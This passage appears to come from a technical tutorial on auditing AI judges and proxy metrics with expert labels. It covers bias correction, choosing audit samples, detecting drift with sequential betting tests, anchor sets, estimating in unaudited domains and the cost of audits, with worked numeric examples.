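The judge still saves some expert reviewing. Without it, the 400 expert verdicts would give a margin of about 0.048, and reaching 0.04 would take about 560. A developer can reduce the margin slightly further by weighting the judge's scores, replacing f with λ × f in both terms. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the metric is biased. The best weight here is about 0.65, which reduces the margin to 0.037.

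With the best weight and plenty of proxy readings, the proxy reduces the number of audits needed by a fraction of roughly R², its squared correlation with the target. In this example R² is 0.41, so the judge reduces the audits needed by about 41%. Chen and colleagues note that when the target and the proxy are both yes-or-no, no other estimator that is unbiased in large samples can do better. Scoring more answers with a weak judge therefore can't make up for a shortage of audits.

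The correction also adds noise. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) prove in *proxymate* that correcting a proxy that is already accurate increases the mean squared error. If the judge had no average error, its raw mean would be accurate to within 0.01, and the correction would widen the margin of error to 0.04. But a developer who skips the correction needs other evidence that the average error is close to zero.

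### Choosing the cases to audit

The formula is valid only if the audited cases represent the population of use. Suppose the 400 audits date from last winter, when the judge's average excess was 0.08, and the developer uses them to correct scores from this summer, when the excess is 0.20. The estimate is still 0.62 ± 0.04, but experts would now approve only 50% of answers. With 40,000 winter audits, the estimate would narrow to 0.62 ± 0.01 but would still be 0.12 too high.

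Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues ran simulations in which the relation between proxy and target varied across domains. When they pooled audits from other domains, the intervals covered the true value less often as the samples grew. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that most methods for correcting an AI judge's bias assume matching calibration and test data, and can fail when the two differ.

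An audit sample can also be unrepresentative of its own period. Darmon and colleagues describe a team at Meta that wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a review queue full of suspicious cases. The estimates differed widely:

| Method | Estimated share of scams |
|---|---|
| Expert labels as they stood | 31.9% |
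| Proxy, uncorrected | 13.9% |
| Proxy, after prediction-powered inference | 10.7% |
| Expert labels, reweighted to resemble all accounts | 3.0% |

Prediction-powered inference moved the proxy in the right direction but left it at more than three times the reweighted figure, because it took the queue to be typical. (Darmon and colleagues altered the published numbers for confidentiality but say that the relative sizes hold.)

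The 3.0% is uncertain too, because few of the labelled accounts resembled ordinary ones. Reweighting multiplies each case by the share of its kind in the population divided by its share in the sample. In an invented example, 360 of 400 audited accounts are suspicious and 40 are ordinary, while 95% of all accounts are ordinary. Each ordinary account then gets a weight of 9.5 and each suspicious one a weight of 0.056. The effective sample size is

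(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 400² / 3,611 = 44

The 400 audits therefore give about as much precision as 44 audits drawn at random. The weights also assume that ordinary accounts in the queue are like those outside it, which may be false if something drew a reviewer's attention to the queued accounts.

A random draw from current cases avoids both problems. A developer who wants to audit more rare cases can oversample them at a chosen rate and will then know the correct weights from the start. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds two precautions. Cases from the same user session are not independent, so the developer should sample whole sessions or account for the dependence in the analysis. Once the developer has used audit results to modify a system, testing the modified system needs a fresh sample.

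### Plots for each form of divergence

For each audited case, the error is the prediction minus the target, f(M) − Y. If the developer has also recorded the date, the kind of case, the direction in which the proxy was moving and the version of the system, the errors can help distinguish the forms of divergence:

| Form of divergence | What to plot or fit | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Average error by subgroup and period | The overall error changes while each subgroup's error stays the same |
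| Concept shift | Average error by subgroup and period | The error changes within a subgroup |
| Seasonal decoupling | Correlation of M and Y after subtracting each one's usual value for the time of year | The correlation is high before the subtraction and low after it |
| Hysteresis | Separate curves of Y against M for rising and falling phases | The curves differ at the same reading |
| Extremal effect | Average error by score range | The error is large only at the highest scores |
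| Goodhart effect from training | Average error against optimisation pressure, such as KL divergence | The error grows as training continues |

Whether a pattern in the errors (prediction minus target) signals a problem depends on what they are plotted against. If f gives the average target at each score, the errors average zero in every score range, so a trend in a plot against the score suggests that f is wrong. A plot of the same errors against the target slopes downwards even when f is correct, because cases with high target values tend to do better than predicted and cases with low values tend to do worse. A Bland–Altman plot, which puts the average of the two measurements on the horizontal axis, slopes the same way but less steeply.

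A regression can combine several of these checks:

error = a + b × summer + c × falling + d × KL divergence

But if the developer released every heavily trained version in summer, the regression cannot separate b from d. Auditing an old version on summer cases as well would separate them.

Splitting the audits also leaves fewer in each group. With 40 audits in each of ten score ranges, the margin of error for each range is about 0.12. Even if the proxy is accurate in every range, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look wrong at the 5% level. Developers should therefore decide in advance which groups matter most, or confirm a surprising pattern with new audits.

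In an invented training run, experts audit 400 answers from each of four saved versions of a model:

| KL divergence from the starting model | Judge's approval | Approval after correction | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 5 nats | 66% | 64% | 2 points |
| 10 nats | 70% | 63% | 7 points |
| 20 nats | 73% | 55% | 18 points |

Each corrected figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two of them has a margin of about 6. The developer can be confident that the last version is worse than the second, but can't tell whether the peak was nearer 5 nats or 10. That uncertainty matters little if the curve is as flat around its peak as the ones Gao and colleagues measured for reward models.

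### Audits needed to compare two periods

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the judge's average error has changed since last quarter. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of audits in each period is

n = 2 × (standard deviation of the errors)² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (change to detect)²

With a standard deviation of 0.40 and a change of 0.05, the required sample size is 2 × 0.16 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 audits in each period. If there are plenty of judge scores, the same number of audits is enough to detect a change of 0.05 in expert approval itself.

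| Change to detect | Audits in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 0.025 | 4,000 |

The 400 audits gave a reasonable estimate for one period, but with that many the developer could reliably detect only changes of about 0.08 or more. The developer would need about 5,000 audits per period to detect a change of 0.05 in each of five subgroups.

### Checking again and again

The sample-size formula covers a single comparison. A developer who repeats the test after every new audit risks a false alarm each time. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a test at the 5% level on a rolling window over streams of judge scores in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

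A betting process avoids this. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each audit, multiplies it by

1 + λ × (error − usual error)

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the audit. With a usual error of 0.08 and λ = 0.2, an answer that the judge wrongly approves multiplies the stake by 1.184, a correct verdict by 0.984 and a wrongly rejected answer by 0.784. While the average error remains 0.08, these factors average exactly 1, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1/20. The developer can therefore check after every audit and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the judge began to approve 22.5% of answers wrongly and to reject 2.5% wrongly, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 150 audits.

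*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses sequential tests that raise an alarm only when a model's errors have grown by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes in the inputs do not trigger them. The tests need true labels for at least some cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that need by combining a few true labels with many predicted ones.

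A long-running monitor can also lag behind if it averages over everything since it started. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares such a monitor with one that restarts every 2,000 cases. Under gradual drift, the first monitor's intervals missed the moving average 6.3% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the second. Under sudden bursts of change, the miss rates were 15.6% and 6.5%, against an intended 5%. A shorter window follows changes more closely but uses more labels.

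### Domains with no target data

Sometimes nobody can audit the new cases in time. For example, a company may need to judge an experiment today by an outcome that takes two months to appear. In such situations, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues treat the proxy's errors in the new domain as coming from the same distribution as its errors in past domains. Hsiao and Parast take a similar approach with medical trials.

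The method has four steps:

1. In each past domain, subtract the direct estimate of the target from the proxy estimate.
2. Average these differences to get ρ, the usual bias.
3. Take the variance of the differences and subtract the part due to sampling noise. The result is γ², the spread of the bias across domains, or zero if the result is negative.
4. In the new domain, report the proxy estimate minus ρ, with a margin of 1.96 × √(σ² + γ²), where σ² is the proxy estimate's own sampling variance.

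Suppose the AI judge's average excess in five earlier periods was 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14, with 400 audits in each. Then ρ is 0.08. These five values have a variance of 0.0018, of which 0.0004 is sampling noise, so γ² is 0.0014. If the judge's scores average 0.70 in a new, unaudited period, the estimate is 0.62 ± 0.07. This margin is almost twice as wide as 400 fresh audits would give.

To test the method, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues leave out one past domain at a time. They hide its target data, build an interval from the other domains and check whether it overlaps the interval from direct measurement. They did this with comments from 25 online publications, where the proxy was a classifier's estimate of toxicity, and with a collection of experiments whose outcomes took a long time to appear:

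| Data | Overlap before | Overlap after | Relative width before | Relative width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 64% | 96% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Long-term experiments | 68% | 100% | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Relative width is the width of the proxy interval divided by the width of the interval from direct measurement. The adjusted intervals are wider than the direct ones, so a direct measurement is the better choice once it is available, and the method is useful until then.

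An overlap of 96% is good evidence that the adjusted intervals are much better than the unadjusted ones, but it does not establish that they contain the true value 95% of the time. Two independent 95% intervals of equal width overlap more than 99% of the time if both have correct coverage.

The method needs enough past domains to estimate the spread. In simulations with five domains, the basic version sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend resampling the domains to account for this. Darmon and colleagues consider estimates from fewer than five domains unreliable and advise resampling when there are fewer than about 30.

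A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Darmon and colleagues examined a model that uses early data from an experiment to predict its effect on nonpayment, which takes more than 60 days to appear. Across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variance in the later effects and had the right sign in 23 cases. But when they left out one comparison at a time, the average prediction error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of an effect. The company now uses the model to decide whether an effect is positive, and waits for the real outcome when the size of the effect matters.

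All of this assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, give a reason why it might. Many social and economic changes are the sum of many small causes, and with such changes, the shift in one period may not predict the shift in the next.

Each round of training against a judge pushes the outputs further towards whatever the judge overrates, so its overestimates tend to grow. Suppose the five excesses above are in order of time, from 0.02 to 0.14. If the pattern continues, the next excess will be 0.17 and the true approval rate will be 0.53, below the interval of 0.55 to 0.69. Leaving out one period at a time would not reveal the problem, because all five pairs of intervals overlap. Plotting the excesses by date would reveal it, and a developer could then extend the trend or, better, audit the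 new version.

### Old audits in drifting data

When the relation drifts slowly, old audits are still partly informative. Suppose experts audit 100 answers a month and the judge's average error rises by 0.01 a month. To estimate this month's error, the developer could average the last k months:

| Months averaged | Bias from old data | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
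| 4 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.056 |

A four-month window is much better than a one-month or twelve-month window, but the developer can't know that without knowing how fast the error is drifting. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) give an algorithm for choosing the window from the data in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. For each possible window, the algorithm calculates the average and a margin for noise, then compares the average with that of every shorter window. It treats any difference larger than the two margins combined as bias from old data, and picks the window with the smallest sum of bias and margin. They prove that the resulting estimate's error is close to that of the best window in hindsight, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

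They tested the windows by using them to choose among forecasting models. One task was to estimate the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which drifts slowly, and another was to predict apartment prices in Dubai, which change more abruptly. The table gives the average error:

| Window | Papers (× 0.001) | Apartment prices |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
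| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window avoided the large errors of windows that were much too short or much too long, though it was not the best for either task. A fixed window of 16 periods did just as well, but nobody could have known in advance that 16 would suit both tasks.

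Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not use seasonal patterns. For a proxy with a yearly cycle, audits from last July may be more relevant to this July than audits from May, but a window that reaches back to last July also includes every month in between.

If the target takes a long time to appear, even the latest audits are old. Bansak and colleagues address this by combining old and new data. They first use an older group to learn how an early outcome predicts the later one, then use a more recent group to learn how people's characteristics predict the early outcome. In data on asylum seekers in the Netherlands and on an early-education programme in the United States, this gave substantially better predictions than using only old long-term outcomes or only recent short-term ones.

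### New candidate systems

A new system can change the relation between judge and target, so Landesberg and Narayan audit a small sample of each new system's answers. If the calibration's average error on that sample is compatible with zero, the developer keeps the old calibration. If not, the developer recalibrates or stops making claims about that system's quality level. In their test, the calibration passed for three new systems. It failed for a fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful, and overestimated that system's quality by 0.31.

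An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. But with 100 audits and the same standard deviation of 0.40, the test would miss an error of 0.05 about three-quarters of the time, so passing a small audit is weak evidence that an old calibration still works. A stricter rule would be to reuse the calibration only if the whole confidence interval for the error lies within a chosen tolerance.

Lonkar takes the stricter approach with AI agents that propose changes to themselves. The method first measures an update's effect with the everyday evaluator. It then uses a separate calibration sample for that update to estimate an upper limit on how much the evaluator overstates the effect, and subtracts that limit from the measured effect. The agent may keep the update only if the remaining effect is large enough.

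In a simulation, harmful updates lowered true performance by 0.10, and the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25. The procedure accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs without calibration, but accepted no harmful updates with calibration. With 5,000 evaluation cases and 5,000 calibration cases, the calibrated procedure also rejected between a quarter and half of the useful updates, depending on the evaluator's bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all the useful updates.

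Lonkar's planning formulas require even larger samples when the effects are small. For the first update, with two metrics and an overall error rate of 5%, reliably accepting an effect that exceeds the threshold by 0.05 takes about 62,000 evaluation cases and 250,000 calibration cases per metric. The samples are this large because the formulas allow for the widest possible spread of scores and an unlimited number of later updates. A developer who measured the actual spread could use far fewer cases, but the guarantee would be weaker.

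### Errors in the target measurement

Experts make mistakes too. With yes-or-no verdicts, even random mistakes bias the result. If experts record the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whatever the answer, then

measured approval = 0.1 + 0.8 × true approval

A true rate of 62% appears as 59.6%, and a true rate of 10% appears as 18%. A 5-point change appears as a 4-point change, so detecting it takes about 1,570 audits in each period instead of 1,000.

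Having a second expert judge some of the cases can show how often experts make random mistakes. If two experts each make mistakes on 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. A developer who observes 18% disagreement can therefore infer the 10% error rate and correct the bias those errors cause.

A second opinion can't reveal mistakes that all the experts share, such as approving wrong answers because they sound confident. Lonkar acknowledges that if the reference procedure is systematically wrong, the guarantee holds only relative to that procedure, and asks evaluators to report how often human raters disagree. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 rather than people as their reference, so their results show how well a cheap judge can predict GPT-5's scores.

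The reference can also change over time. Li considers a company that scores every answer with a cheap AI judge and some of them with a stronger judge, which serves as the reference. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse or the provider may have updated the stronger judge. Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled answers that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The answers and labels never change, so any change in their scores beyond random variation must come from the judge.

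Li ran one betting process on the product and another on the anchors, and identified the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm came before the product alarm or within a set time after it. When Li replaced one version of the judge with another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt, which also made the product look worse, was harder to identify, but the method was still correct in 110 of 120 runs. The anchor alarm has to come quickly, because otherwise the product alarm comes first and the developer may try to fix a product that wasn't broken.

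Developers could apply the same idea to people by mixing old answers into the experts' queue without telling the experts. In the coding example, the reviewers began to accept fewer short patches. If they also rejected old patches they had once accepted, their standard must have changed. Developers should correct for that change if they want to know whether the patches have become worse, but use the new standard if they want to know what these reviewers will accept.

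An anchor set can't replace fresh audits, because a judge may score the old answers exactly as before and still overrate new answers that contain a phrase the old ones don't.

### The cost of frequent audits

At ten minutes per review, 1,000 audits a month take about 167 hours, roughly the workload of one full-time reviewer. Doing 1,000 audits a week would require more than four full-time reviewers.

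Landesberg and Narayan report that comparing five systems with their approach cost one-fourteenth as much as labelling every answer. A reference label cost 16 times as much as a judge's score, so that figure is consistent with labelling 5% of only one system's answers. Auditing all five systems by labelling 5% of each one's answers would raise the cost to about one-ninth of full labelling.

Li's monitor cost about 64% as much as using the stronger judge on every answer, or 21% in a version that was less sensitive to changes. Part of the cost comes from the cheap judge, which scores every answer at an eighth of the stronger judge's price. The anchor set needs human labels only once, so it adds little to the cost of human review.

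Audits are more useful if the developer collects them steadily. A developer who can afford 12,000 reviews a year and draws 1,000 at random each month can detect a change of 0.05 in the judge's average error from one month to the next. By pooling the same reviews by year, the developer can detect a change of about 0.015 in the average from one year to the next.
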